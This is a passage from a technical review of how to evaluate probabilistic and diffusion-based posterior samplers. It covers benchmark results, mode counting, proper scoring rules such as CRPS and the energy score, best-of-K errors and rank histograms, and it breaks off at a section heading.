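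| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| Too wide (−2 or +2) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The normal model has the right mean and standard deviation, but it often returns values near 0, which never occur in the true distribution. The Wasserstein distance is the same for three quite different failures. MMD depends heavily on the kernel width h. The wide kernel barely separates the normal model from the faithful one, and changing h reverses the ranking of the collapsed model and the model that always returns 0.

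Averaging over directions can also hide local errors. Yao and colleagues use 128 smooth directions, in which neighbouring pixels have similar weights, so that differences between neighbouring pixels do not cancel out. But a lesion of 40 pixels in an image of 16,384 has little effect on the weighted sum of pixels, so a model whose samples never include the lesion could still get a good score.

### PosteriorBench

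PosteriorBench has four problems. In the Darcy flow problem, the model recovers a two-valued map of rock permeability (how easily fluid passes through the rock) from pressure readings at 128 points of a 128 × 128 grid. In the Poisson problem, it recovers a smooth source from 128 readings of the potential the source creates. In the carbon storage problem, it recovers rock permeability from saturation readings at two wells, which cover 1% of the grid. In the light transport problem, it infers the density of a two-layer material from coarse or scattered readings of reflected or transmitted light.

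Yao and colleagues ran eight methods. The table gives the one with the lowest error of the standard deviation on each problem.

| Problem | Best method | Error of mean | Error of standard deviation | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | DDIS | 0.062 | 0.413 | 0.200 |
| Poisson | DDIS | 0.141 | 0.307 | 0.257 |
| Carbon storage | FunDPS | 0.142 | 0.295 | 0.202 |
| Light transport | ES-MDA | 0.125 | 0.201 | 0.284 |

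DDIS and FunDPS are diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image in many small steps. ES-MDA is an older method from reservoir engineering that uses no neural network. The best methods get the mean roughly right, but their standard deviations are off by 20% to 41%. Some of that error is sampling noise. Even a perfect model that supplied 100 draws, as many as the reference keeps, would have an error of about 10% in the standard deviation where the pixel values are roughly normal. Its MMD would be about 0.11 rather than 0, because the estimate compares each sample with itself. The maps for Darcy flow and the Poisson problem show that DDIS and FunDPS mostly underestimate the standard deviation, though a reference that is too wide would produce the same pattern.

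On the light transport problem, a network that produces varied outputs by randomly switching off units has a slightly lower error in the mean than FunDPS (0.155 against 0.161), so it would rank higher if only the mean were scored. But its error in the standard deviation is about three times as large (0.854 against 0.287), and its images are visibly too smooth.

Comparing draws with a single true image can also lead to choosing the wrong model. For the Poisson problem, Yao and colleagues trained the prior of one diffusion method on sources with one fixed smoothness, a narrow range of smoothness, or the full range. The full range gave the lowest error against a single reference image, 0.296 compared with 0.418 for the fixed smoothness. But it also gave the worst MMD, 0.373 compared with 0.267.

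The benchmark also varies the guidance weight, which sets how strongly a diffusion sampler pushes the image towards agreement with the measurement at each step. In theory the weight should be proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the noise level, and the best weight for FunDPS on the Poisson problem did generally grow with 1/σ². At any one noise level, however, different weights were best for different scores, and the standard deviation was often most accurate at a much lower weight than the mean. A strong push fits the measurement but makes the spread too small, while a weak one keeps the draws varied but leaves their mean off target.

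### The Lévy-process benchmark and BIPSDA

Zach and colleagues test three diffusion samplers, C-DPS, DiffPIR and DPnP, on four inverse problems. The problems are removing noise from a signal, undoing a blur, filling in missing values when each value has a 40% chance of being recorded, and reconstructing a signal from some of its Fourier coefficients. They use 1,000 test signals for each combination of problem and step distribution.

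The benchmark measures coverage with the known posterior density. For each input, the checker computes the density at each of 50 draws and finds the value that 90% of these densities meet or exceed. The true signal counts as covered if its density is at least that high. Because the true signal is itself a draw from the posterior, a correct sampler covers it about 90% of the time. The table gives the coverage for signals whose steps are normally distributed.

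| Problem | Gibbs reference | C-DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Deblurring | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Missing values | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Fourier | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

A sampler can have a coverage of 0 even if it returns different signals, because small errors in spread add up across 64 dimensions. If the posterior is normal and every draw lies 10% too close to the mean, the coverage of a 90% region falls to 52%. At 20% it falls to 11%, and at 30% to about half a percent. If the checker tested each position separately, a sampler whose spread is 20% too small would still cover 81% of the true values.

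A sampler can have poor coverage even when the average of its draws is nearly perfect. On the deblurring problem with normal steps, the average of DiffPIR's draws has a squared error only about 1.6% larger than the best possible, but the sampler's coverage is 0. This is partly because Zach and colleagues tuned each sampler to minimize the error of the average. Other settings might give better coverage.

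Coverage can also be too high. When some steps of the signal are exactly zero, C-DPS and DiffPIR have a coverage of 1.00 on all four problems. This is probably because a sampler built on normal noise almost never produces a step of exactly zero, so its draws have a far lower density than any true signal. Draws far from the posterior can therefore have full coverage. When such signals have missing values, the Gibbs reference itself has a coverage of 0.86, about four standard errors below 0.90 for 1,000 signals, so it is less reliable than the other references.

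The benchmark can also separate errors of the algorithm from errors of the trained network. A diffusion sampler uses a network to estimate the clean signal from a noisy one, and Gibbs sampling can compute the same estimate almost exactly. Replacing the network with Gibbs sampling left the coverage with normal steps almost unchanged. For DPnP on the deblurring problem, for example, it was 0.12 before and after. A better network would therefore not have calibrated these samplers, at least with the same settings. The published version, *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion-Posterior-Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2026), concludes that none of the tested algorithms is calibrated.

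Scope Crafts and Villa tested nine algorithms from a family they call BIPSDA. The algorithms combine three ways of approximating the clean outcome behind a noisy one with three ways of then taking the measurement into account. One of the nine is DiffPIR. The unknown always has ten values, and there are four measurements:

- eight of the ten values, with noise of 0.1, which leaves a single mode
- eight of the ten values, with noise of 5, which leaves several modes
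- fifteen X-ray readings, with the random counting noise of real detectors
- the squares of five weighted sums of the values, with noise of 25, which imitates phase retrieval in optics

Several of the algorithms did well on the first three problems, but all of them failed on phase retrieval. Squaring removes the sign, so an outcome y and its mirror image −y give the same measurement. The prior has modes at −5 and +5, and a sampler has to find both and weight them correctly. A sampler can do well on one problem with ten unknowns and fail on another with the same unknowns and prior.

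### Why diffusion samplers distort the posterior

These samplers start from a diffusion model of the prior and use the measurement only while they generate an image. At each step the sampler holds a noisy image z. To steer it, the sampler needs p(x|z), the probability of the measurement given the noisy image. The forward operator only gives p(x|y), for a clean image. The two are related by an average over all clean images that could lie behind z:

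p(x|z) = Σ p(x|y) · p(y|z)

Computing this sum at every step takes too much computation, so the samplers replace p(y|z) with something simpler. C-DPS uses a single point, the average clean image, while other methods use a normal distribution around that average.

The two-valued example shows the damage. Suppose the measurement is +1 with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and z is y plus noise of variance v. The push towards +1 is the rate at which log p(x|z) increases as z moves up. In units of 1/v, it has these values:

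| Probability of +1 given z alone | Exact push | Single point | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 1.93 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

When z is halfway between the two outcomes, the average clean value is 0, which never occurs. The single-point method treats 0 as certain, and because 0 disagrees with the measurement, it pushes four times too hard. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, it would push 100 times too hard. When z is close to −1, the exact push is large because the measurement makes −1 very unlikely. Both approximations push much too weakly there, because a small change in z barely changes the average clean value. As a result, a sampler that has drifted towards the wrong mode tends to stay there. Rescaling the push cannot fix this, since the same method pushes too hard in one place and too weakly in another. This helps explain why no single guidance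 weight worked in PosteriorBench.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, observed such failures directly. They replace the prior with a large number of samples from it. The posterior at every step is then a known mixture of normal distributions, one per sample, weighted by how well that sample explains the measurement. The checker can therefore see at which step a sampler goes wrong, as well as whether its final draws are wrong. The mixture matches the true posterior more closely with more samples, but the last steps, where little noise is left, need far more of them.

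In their experiments, the methods that use a normal distribution settled on modes of the prior too early. They put the wrong weights on the modes and sometimes produced outcomes that the measurement rules out. Depending on its guidance weight, C-DPS could produce outcomes that fit the measurement but not the prior, or the reverse. A prior with several modes was enough to cause these errors, even with the exact prior, a linear measurement, normal noise and a posterior with a single mode. Early errors also tend to persist because each step changes the image only slightly. *Improving Diffusion Inverse Problem Solving with Decoupled Noise Annealing* addresses this by allowing larger changes between steps.

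### Counting modes

Leaving out an important mode can have little effect on the distance between a model's samples and the reference samples. If a model omits a mode with 5% of the probability and spreads that 5% over the other modes in their correct proportions, MMD² is at most 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. With 100 draws against 100 reference samples, the omission raises the expected MMD from about 0.11 to at most 0.13, well below the 0.20 to 0.28 that the best methods in PosteriorBench score. The checker therefore needs to count modes as well.

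The procedure is to assign each draw to the nearest known mode and compare the counts with the true probabilities. If K draws include nⱼ draws of mode j, which has true probability pⱼ, the usual statistic is

χ² = Σ (nⱼ − K·pⱼ)² / (K·pⱼ)

For a faithful model with J modes, the test statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, provided that every expected count K·pⱼ is at least about 5. If any expected count is smaller, the checker can simulate the multinomial distribution, which describes counts of independent draws over several categories, and see how often a faithful model would do at least as badly.

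In the example with weights of 23%, 40% and 37%, suppose 100 draws split 10, 45 and 45. The statistic is 9.5, and a faithful model would reach that value less than 1% of the time. If 16 draws split 2, 7 and 7, about the same imbalance, the statistic is 1.0, and a faithful model would exceed it 61% of the time. If the checker has only reference samples, not exact probabilities, the test must also allow for the randomness of the reference counts.

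Kohl and colleagues used mode counting in 2018 to test the Probabilistic U-Net on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes. They created ambiguity by randomly switching five labels to new ones. For example, "sidewalk" became "sidewalk 2" with probability 8/17 and "road" became "road 2" with probability 4/17. The five switches give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, with known probabilities from 0.5% to 10.9%. The model's draws reproduced the combinations at close to the right frequencies, and more accurately than the other methods they tried.

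Because the switches did not depend on the image, the true probabilities were the same for every image and the counts could be pooled over many images. However, a model that always drew "sidewalk 2" for 8/17 of the images and never for the rest would match the expected pooled count for that label, even though its probabilities were wrong for every image. Detecting this error requires many draws for the same image.

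The number of draws needed follows from simple arithmetic. The chance that K independent draws all miss a mode with probability w is (1 − w)ᴷ. For a 5% mode and 16 draws, the number often used for lung scans, this is 0.95¹⁶ = 44%. To see the mode at least once with 95% probability, the checker needs about 3/w draws:

| Probability of the mode | Chance that 16 draws miss it | Draws needed to see it with 95% probability |
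|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 14 |
| 10% | 19% | 29 |
| 5% | 44% | 59 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 92% | 598 |

By the same arithmetic, if a mode doesn't appear in 16 draws, the model may still give it a probability of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. Estimating a mode's probability takes more draws than seeing it once, about 460 to estimate a 5% probability to within two percentage points. The reference set also has to be large enough, since 100 reference samples miss a 1% mode 37% of the time.

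### When nobody has listed the modes

The researchers created the modes in the street scenes, but in a physical problem the checker usually has to define them. The checker can cluster the reference samples and treat each cluster as a mode. The result depends on the number of clusters and on how the checker measures distance between images. Pixel distance may separate two images that show the same rock channel shifted slightly to one side, and group together two images that differ only in a small gap that blocks the flow.

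The checker should fix the clusters before looking at the model's draws. It should use half of the reference samples to define the clusters and the other half to count how many samples fall in each, because clusters fit the samples that defined them slightly too well. The checker also needs a category for draws that lie far from every cluster. Without it, an outcome that the measurement rules out would count towards the nearest real mode, and the test would miss the invented modes that Burns and Fridovich-Keil describe.

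When the samples will inform a decision, it's often better to define modes by a yes-or-no question. In the Darcy flow problem, the checker could ask whether a channel of permeable rock connects two given points. In the carbon storage problem, the checker could ask whether the gas reaches a certain distance from the well. The checker can then compare the model's probability of "yes" with the reference. A model can be right on these questions and wrong on others, so the checker should choose them before seeing the results.

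### From synthetic problems to real data

A failure on a synthetic problem is usually more informative than a pass. If a sampler gives the wrong spread with an exact prior and a known linear measurement, it is unlikely to do better with a learned prior and real noise. But the failure may come from the settings rather than the method. Zach and colleagues found that briefly adjusting DiffPIR's settings by hand reduced its error by almost 10 decibels, nearly a factor of ten, on one problem with extreme jumps.

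A pass is stronger evidence the more closely the synthetic prior resembles the real one. Zach and colleagues argue that mixtures of normal distributions, the usual choice for such tests, make samplers look too good because these mixtures rarely produce extreme values. They show that Apple's share price and columns of pixels in photographs both have larger jumps than a normal distribution would produce. A synthetic prior can also be too simple in other ways, such as having only ten dimensions and three modes when the real prior describes a patient's anatomy.

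A method's ranking can also change from one synthetic problem to the next. ES-MDA had the lowest error of the standard deviation on PosteriorBench's light transport problem, 0.20, and the highest of all eight methods on Darcy flow, 1.75. Since rankings can differ this much between two simulated physics problems, there is little reason to expect them to hold for data from a hospital scanner.

A synthetic problem can test the same algorithm that a diffusion sampler of the kind described above would use on real data, though with a different network for the prior. A model that learns to map measurements directly to images must be retrained for each synthetic problem, so a pass is evidence for the architecture and training method but little evidence about the network a hospital would use.

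A checker can get closer to real data by using the hospital's own forward operator and a prior learned from the hospital's images. They draw an image from the learned prior, simulate its scan and run the sampler on the simulated scan. This tests whether the sampler is faithful to the learned prior, but not whether that prior matches the patients. Testing the match requires outcomes from real patients, and each scan usually has only one.

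## Scoring draws against one observed outcome

Most real datasets have only one outcome per input, so checking a model usually means averaging a score over many inputs. The score has to be a proper scoring rule, or the wrong model can get the better average.

### Proper scoring rules and CRPS

A scoring rule scores the model's distribution against the observed outcome, and lower scores are better here. If outcomes follow the distribution p, the rule is proper when no distribution has a lower expected score than p. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (Ziel and Berk, 2019) calls it strictly proper when p alone has the lowest expected score. The squared error of a single draw is not proper, since in the two-valued example a model that always returns 0 has a lower expected score than the faithful one. The squared error of the averaged draws is proper but not strictly proper, because every model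 with the right mean has the same, lowest expected score.

For a single number, the standard strictly proper rule is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). With K draws s₁ to s_K and the outcome y, it is

CRPS = (1/K) Σ |sᵢ − y| − (1/2K²) Σ |sᵢ − sⱼ|

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, minus half the average distance between draws. With K draws, dividing by K(K − 1) instead of K² in the second average removes the bias from comparing draws with themselves, as it does for the generalized energy distance (GED). For a model that always returns the same value, CRPS equals the absolute error, so a checker can use it to compare generative models with conventional ones that make a single prediction.

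CRPS is strictly proper because it adds up the errors of many yes-or-no forecasts. For every threshold t, the draws give a probability f that the outcome is at most t. The forecast's error is (1 − f)² if that happens and f² if it doesn't, and CRPS is the integral of these errors over all t. If the event's true probability is r, the expected error is

r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f² = (f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The model affects only the (f − r)² term, which is zero when f = r. The total is therefore lowest only when the model gives the right probability at every threshold, and so has the right distribution.

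The same reasoning extends to a dataset, because the score averaged over many inputs approaches the average of the expected scores at each input. Any error in the model's distribution at one input increases that average, so errors at different inputs cannot cancel as they can in average coverage. In the simulated weather forecast described earlier, the forecaster who ignores the day's conditions has perfect average coverage but an expected CRPS of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the forecaster who knows them.

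The table scores the five models from the two-valued example.

| Model | Squared error of one draw | Average distance between draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Collapsed on +1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Too wide (−2 or +2) | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal | 2 | 1.13 | 0.60 |

Unlike squared error, CRPS ranks the faithful model first. But like the Wasserstein distance, it gives three very different failures the same score, because propriety determines only which model comes first, not the order of the wrong ones. The normal model scores almost as well as the faithful one, as it did under MMD with a wide kernel.

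The faithful model scores better only on average. It scores 0.5 whichever outcome occurs, while the collapsed model scores 0 when the outcome is +1 and 2 when it is −1. Over ten such inputs, the collapsed model still has the better average about 5% of the time.

A checker also doesn't know the lowest score that any model could reach, because the term r(1 − r) depends on how uncertain the outcome really is, and one outcome per input doesn't show that. A CRPS of 0.5 is perfect in this example but could be poor in another problem. CRPS can therefore rank models, but it can't establish that a model's draws match the true spread of outcomes.

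### Outcomes with many pixels

The simplest way to score a whole image is to compute CRPS at each pixel and add up the results. Remy and colleagues point out that any model with the right distribution at each pixel minimises this sum, regardless of how its pixels vary together.

Suppose two pixels always have the same value, so the outcome is (+1, +1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability. One model returns these two images equally often. Another chooses +1 or −1 for each pixel independently with equal probability, so half its images are (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). Under both models, each pixel has a CRPS of 0.5 and the sum over the two pixels is 1.0.

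The energy score replaces the absolute difference with the distance between whole images:

ES = E‖s − y‖ − ½·E‖s − s′‖

Here s and s′ are again independent draws. The faithful model's draws are at distance 0 or √8 from the outcome, so its score is 1.414 − 0.707 = 0.707. The independent model scores 1.707 − 0.854 = 0.854, so the energy score detects the error. Some papers, including one by Remy and colleagues, leave out the factor ½ and double the first term, which doubles every score.

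The energy score can be computed from draws alone, so *ESP* (2026) uses it to train an action-generating model whose density cannot be computed. The score remains strictly proper when its distances are raised to a power β between 0 and 2. At exactly 2, the spread terms cancel and only the squared error of the average draw remains.

The expected energy score equals half the GED, computed with the energy score's distance instead of 1 − IoU, plus half the average distance between two true outcomes. One outcome per input is not enough to estimate the second term, but that term is the same for every model. A checker can therefore rank models as if several outcomes were available, but cannot tell how far a model's GED is from zero.

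The variogram score looks only at differences between pixels:

VS = Σ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|sᵢ − sⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of pixels, sometimes with weights, and p is usually 0.5 or 1. With p = 0.5, the faithful model scores 0 in the two-pixel example and the independent one scores 1. But models that always return (0, 0) or always return (5, 5) also score 0, because their two pixels never differ. The variogram score is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and it can only supplement a score that checks the pixel values.

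### Doubts about the energy score in high dimension

Pinson and Tastu argued in 2013, from a study of two normally distributed variables, that the energy score barely distinguishes right from wrong dependence between variables. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) reports that Scheuerer and Hamill found the same with more variables in 2015 and proposed the variogram score in response. Ziel and Berk re-examined the 2013 study and found instead that the energy score detects errors comparably well, including errors in dependence. Alexander and Coulon found in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) that the variogram score with p = 0.5 did better in simulations based on commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates.

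Part of the dispute is about how to measure a score's sensitivity to a wrong model. The rise in score matters if it is large compared with the noise, even if it is only a tiny percentage. Ziel and Berk therefore use the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two models' scores by its standard error.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, made up of 50 pairs like the one in the two-pixel example, and the two pixels in each pair always flip together. A model that flips all 100 independently has an energy score only 0.13% above the faithful model's, compared with 21% for a single pair. With 100 draws, the score for one input varies by about 1% by chance, so a checker would need over a thousand inputs to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. A checker who knows which pixels are paired can detect it much more easily by adding up each pair and computing the CRPS of the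 sum. The faithful model then scores 1.0 and the independent one 1.25, however many pairs the image has.

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured this kind of detection by creating forecasts with known errors and computing each score's power, the chance of detecting the error when the false alarm rate is 5%. They set the size of each error so that the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density the model gives to the outcome, would detect it 80% of the time from 30 outcomes. The table gives the power averaged over different numbers of variables, with the best number of draws for each.

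| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too high in every variable | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Correlations missing | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| One mode missing | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The last row matters most for mode collapse, because all three scores do little better than chance there. But these errors are subtle by design, and larger ones are easier to detect. In a more realistic test, Marcotte and colleagues fitted a model to solar power data with 9,864 values per outcome and treated it as the truth. With 100 draws and 30 outcomes, the energy and variogram scores always detected a forecast without correlations, but CRPS had a power of 0.05, no better than the false alarm rate. When the forecast was too high by a small constant, CRPS always detected it, while the energy score had a power of 0.19 and the variogram score 0.05.

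Reporting several scores is therefore safer than looking for the best one. More test cases also help and are often available. Marcotte and colleagues note that forecasting papers typically test on 7 periods of an electricity dataset that has 5,790 time points. The log-likelihood would be the most sensitive choice, but many generative models cannot compute it.

### Best-of-K error

A popular alternative is to draw K samples, keep the one closest to the observed outcome and report its error. This is meant to avoid penalizing a model for also returning other plausible outcomes. Maximum Dice, which researchers use for the lung scans, works the same way.

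The result is not a proper score. Suppose two outcomes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the error is 0 if any draw matches the observed outcome and 1 otherwise. A model that draws the common outcome with probability q has the expected error

0.9(1 − q)ᴷ + 0.1qᴷ

For K of 2 or more, this is lowest when q/(1 − q) = 9^(1/(K − 1)).

| Draws K | Best probability for the common outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
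| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.56 |

A single draw favours a collapsed model. Many draws favour a model that treats both outcomes as almost equally likely, because once several draws cover the common outcome, another adds little, while a draw of the rare outcome can still prevent a large error. The true probability scores best only with K = 2 draws, where the formula happens to match the expected squared error of a yes-or-no forecast.

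*Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) studies a loss that scores only the closest of K draws to the observed outcome. For continuous outcomes and large K, it shows that the best-scoring density is proportional to the square root of the true density. Thiede and Brahma confirmed this by simulation with a normal distribution, where the best-scoring density is also normal but has a standard deviation 41% too large.

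They state the result for any number of dimensions, but the exponent should depend on that number. In d dimensions, the distance from a point to the nearest of many draws shrinks roughly as the density of draws to the power −1/d. Minimising the expected distance then makes the density of draws proportional to the true density to the power d/(d + 1). This is the square root for a single number, but the power is 2/3 for a position on a map, where a normal distribution would come out 22% too wide. The distortion is smaller in higher dimensions, if there are enough draws for the approximation to hold.

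Thiede and Brahma studied models that predict where cars and pedestrians will go, which researchers both trained and compared using this error. They warn that the comparison is unfair when only some of the models were trained on it. They recommend also reporting the log-likelihood of the true position at each time step, which a checker can estimate from draws because a position has only two coordinates.

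### What motion-forecasting benchmarks use now

*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) calls best-of-K errors the dominant evaluation tools in this field and says they give only a narrow view of performance. The usual version, minFDE, is the distance between the true endpoint and the nearest predicted one. A model typically outputs six trajectories, each with a confidence. It chooses these six rather than sampling them at random, so the table above does not apply directly. But minFDE still ignores the confidences, and a model can lower it by placing several trajectories close together around the most likely outcome.

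The two main benchmarks now rank models with scores that use the confidences. According to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026), the main score on Argoverse 2 is Brier-minFDE. It adds (1 − p)² to minFDE, where p is the confidence of the trajectory closest to the truth (*SHARP*, 2026). The best-scoring confidences match the true probabilities when there are two possible outcomes, but generally not when there are more. For example, if three outcomes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the model predicts all three endpoints exactly, and the confidences must add up to 1, the best-scoring confidences are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The full Brier score would avoid this by also adding the squares of the other confidences.

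Waymo's benchmark uses soft mean average precision (soft mAP). A prediction counts as correct if it is the most confident one inside a window around the true endpoint. Other predictions in the window are ignored, and those outside it are false alarms. The score combines precision and recall over all confidence levels. Waymo's interaction prediction challenge ranks entries by soft mAP averaged over 3, 5 and 8 seconds, with the miss rate as a secondary metric. Soft mAP depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all of them would leave the score unchanged, so it cannot test whether predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 80% of the time.

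Knoche and colleagues observe that minFDE favours clustered trajectories, while soft mAP favours spread-out ones. They propose training a model on the log-likelihood and then choosing, for each benchmark score, the six trajectories with the best expected score under the model's own distribution. Their model set new best results on every metric of the Waymo benchmark.

This procedure also turns any benchmark score into a proper one. If the model's distribution is the true one, the six trajectories chosen from it have the best expected score of any six, so no other model can do better on average. The new score isn't strictly proper, because quite different distributions can lead to the same six trajectories.

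### PSNR of single draws, and diversity on its own

Papers on image reconstruction usually report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is squared error on a logarithmic scale, with higher values better. Remy and colleagues split the expected squared error of a single draw into two parts:

E‖s − y‖² = ‖average draw − y‖² + total variance of the draws

The variance of a model's draws adds to their expected squared error, so a model can raise its PSNR by shrinking their spread without making the mean of its draws more accurate. A draw from the true distribution has twice the expected squared error of the best single guess, which lowers its PSNR by 3 decibels.

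Remy and colleagues found this effect when they retrained overconfident models on three imaging problems, including MRI. Their method widened the spread by 15% to 58%, and the PSNR of single draws fell by 0.35 to 1.9 decibels. The PSNR of the averaged draws did not change on two of the problems, but it fell by 0.8 decibels on MRI, so the MRI model also became somewhat less accurate. The average of many draws is therefore a better measure of accuracy than a single draw. With 32 draws from a faithful model, the remaining variance lowers the PSNR by only about 0.13 decibels.

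Reporting diversity alone has the opposite problem, because it favors models that are too wide. In the two-valued example, the too-wide model has the largest distance between draws, but the model with the best CRPS has half that distance.

In *One-to-Many*, Shimotsumagari, Uchida and Takezaki (2026) report both diversity and accuracy for a model that turns sketches of shoes and handbags into photos. Their data have one real photo per sketch. They draw five photos per sketch, then measure the average distance between those photos and the average distance from them to the real one. They note that the second measure penalises valid alternatives, such as the same shoe in another colour, so they read the two measures together as a trade-off.

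Subtracting half of the first measure from the second would give a score with the same form as the energy score. But both measures use LPIPS, which adds up squared differences between a neural network's internal features, so the score would depend on the draws only through their average features, as with β = 2 above. Taking the square root of each LPIPS distance before averaging would avoid this.

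### Rankings that reverse

Baattrup and colleagues compared several of these measures on a problem with a known answer. The outcome, z, is equally likely to be any number between −5 and 5. The input is z² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which leaves the sign of z unknown. An input of 9 therefore has two likely outcomes, near −3 and +3.

Four neural networks were trained on 50,000 cases and tested on 10,000. The regression network returns one value. The Gaussian network returns a mean and a standard deviation, and the mixture network returns these for each of two peaks. The normalizing flow, which transforms random noise into outcomes, can represent a distribution of almost any shape. For the last three networks, the table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of single draws.

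| Model | RMSE | CRPS | Coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 2.877 | 2.487 | – |
| One-peaked Gaussian | 4.049 | 1.509 | 0.0057 |
| Mixture of two peaks | 4.062 | 1.286 | 0.0109 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.091 | 1.285 | 0.0117 |

The regression network has the lowest RMSE because it returns roughly 0 for every input. The flow's RMSE is about √2 times as large, as expected for a faithful model, and its CRPS is about half the regression network's. Even without noise, the best possible CRPS would be 1.25, and the flow and the mixture both come close to it. When Baattrup and colleagues averaged the flow's 500 draws for each input, its RMSE fell to 2.879 and its CRPS rose to 2.486, almost exactly the regression network's scores. They also compared the pooled draws with the pooled outcomes, which favoured the same two models as CRPS.

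The mixture has the right form for this problem, but training doesn't always find both peaks. With random starting values, the mixture often collapsed to a single peak, so Baattrup and colleagues set the peaks' starting positions to −1 and +1 by hand.

The one-peaked Gaussian has the smallest average gap between a region's stated probability and its coverage (last column of the table). But its regions are hardly useful, since the 90% region spans more than half of the range from −5 to 5. The regions of the flow and the mixture are a few times narrower and consist of two separate intervals around the likely outcomes.

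The differences in coverage are probably also noise. Baattrup and colleagues adjusted each model's regions on 1,000 test cases (conformal calibration), then measured coverage on the other 9,000. This adjustment gives any model roughly the right average coverage, whatever its original spread. With this many cases, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.010. The column therefore shows that the adjustment worked, but it is weak evidence about the models' own calibration.

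The ranking also reversed on simulated particle collisions, in which two neutrinos escape the detector and leave the paths of a pair of top quarks uncertain. For one angle between the decay products, a regression network had a lower RMSE than the best flow (1.506 against 1.780) but a higher CRPS (0.943 against 0.552). A second flow had almost the same CRPS, 0.566, but its coverage error was 0.089, compared with 0.024 for the best flow, because its regions contained too few outcomes. Baattrup and colleagues suspect that the second flow's approximate density is part of the cause. That explanation is incomplete, because conformal calibration's guarantee does not require an accurate density.

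## Rank histograms and coverage curves for single quantities

Proper scoring rules can rank models, but they can't show whether 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. For a single number per case, such as a lesion's volume, a pixel value or tomorrow's temperature, a checker can test this with one observed outcome per input. The checker samples K draws for each case and counts how many are below the observed value, which gives a rank from 0 to K. If four draws give lesion volumes of 2.1, 3.4, 3.9 and 5.0 millilitres and the true volume is 3.6, the rank is 2. The checker then plots how often each rank occurs across many cases.

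A faithful model produces a flat histogram. For any input x, the outcome and the K draws are K + 1 independent values from the same distribution, so the outcome takes each rank with probability 1/(K + 1). This holds at every input, so it also holds for ranks pooled over inputs, even when outcomes are much more uncertain at some inputs than at others.

### Reading the histogram

If the draws are too close together, the outcome often lies below or above all of them, and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too far apart, the outcome usually lies near the middle, and the histogram is dome-shaped. If the draws are mostly too high, low ranks are common and the histogram slopes downwards.

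Suppose the outcomes follow a normal distribution, and the model has the right mean but half the true standard deviation. With many draws, the lowest and highest tenths of the ranks each contain 26% of the outcomes, while each of the two middle tenths contains 5%.

Bias that varies between cases can also produce a U shape. Suppose the spread is correct in every case, but the mean is one standard deviation too high in half the cases and one too low in the rest. Each outer tenth of the histogram then contains 20% of the outcomes, and widening the spread would be the wrong repair. Separate histograms for groups of cases, such as small and large lesions, can reveal the bias if it differs between the groups.

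Ties between the outcome and the draws can distort the histogram. In dry weather, the observed rainfall and all the draws may be zero. No draw is then below the outcome, so the rank is 0, and the histogram takes on an artificial L shape, as *RainAtlas* (2026) explains. The usual remedy is to break ties at random. In its test of radar-based rain forecasts, *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) also leaves out pixels where the observation and all 20 draws are below a rain threshold. This is safe because the rule treats the outcome and the draws alike. Leaving out every pixel where the observation alone was dry would push the remaining ranks upwards, even for a faithful model. Lesion volumes raise the same problem, since some outlines are empty.

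### The probability integral transform and simulation-based calibration

If the model's distribution has a formula, the checker can replace the rank with the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the share of the model's probability that lies below the outcome y. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) states that F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1 if y comes from the distribution F. For example, F(y) is below 0.3 exactly when y is below the model's 30th percentile, which should happen 30% of the time. The rank divided by K estimates F(y).

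Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, credits the method to Dawid and to later work by Diebold, Gunther and Tay, and notes that passing it is necessary but not sufficient for an ideal forecast.

Simulation-based calibration applies the rank check to simulated problems like those described earlier, ranking the true y among the sampler's draws for each simulated x. Because the checker chose the prior and the forward operator, a histogram that is not flat points to an error in the sampler. The method needs only one true value per simulated case, not a reference posterior.

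### Coverage curves

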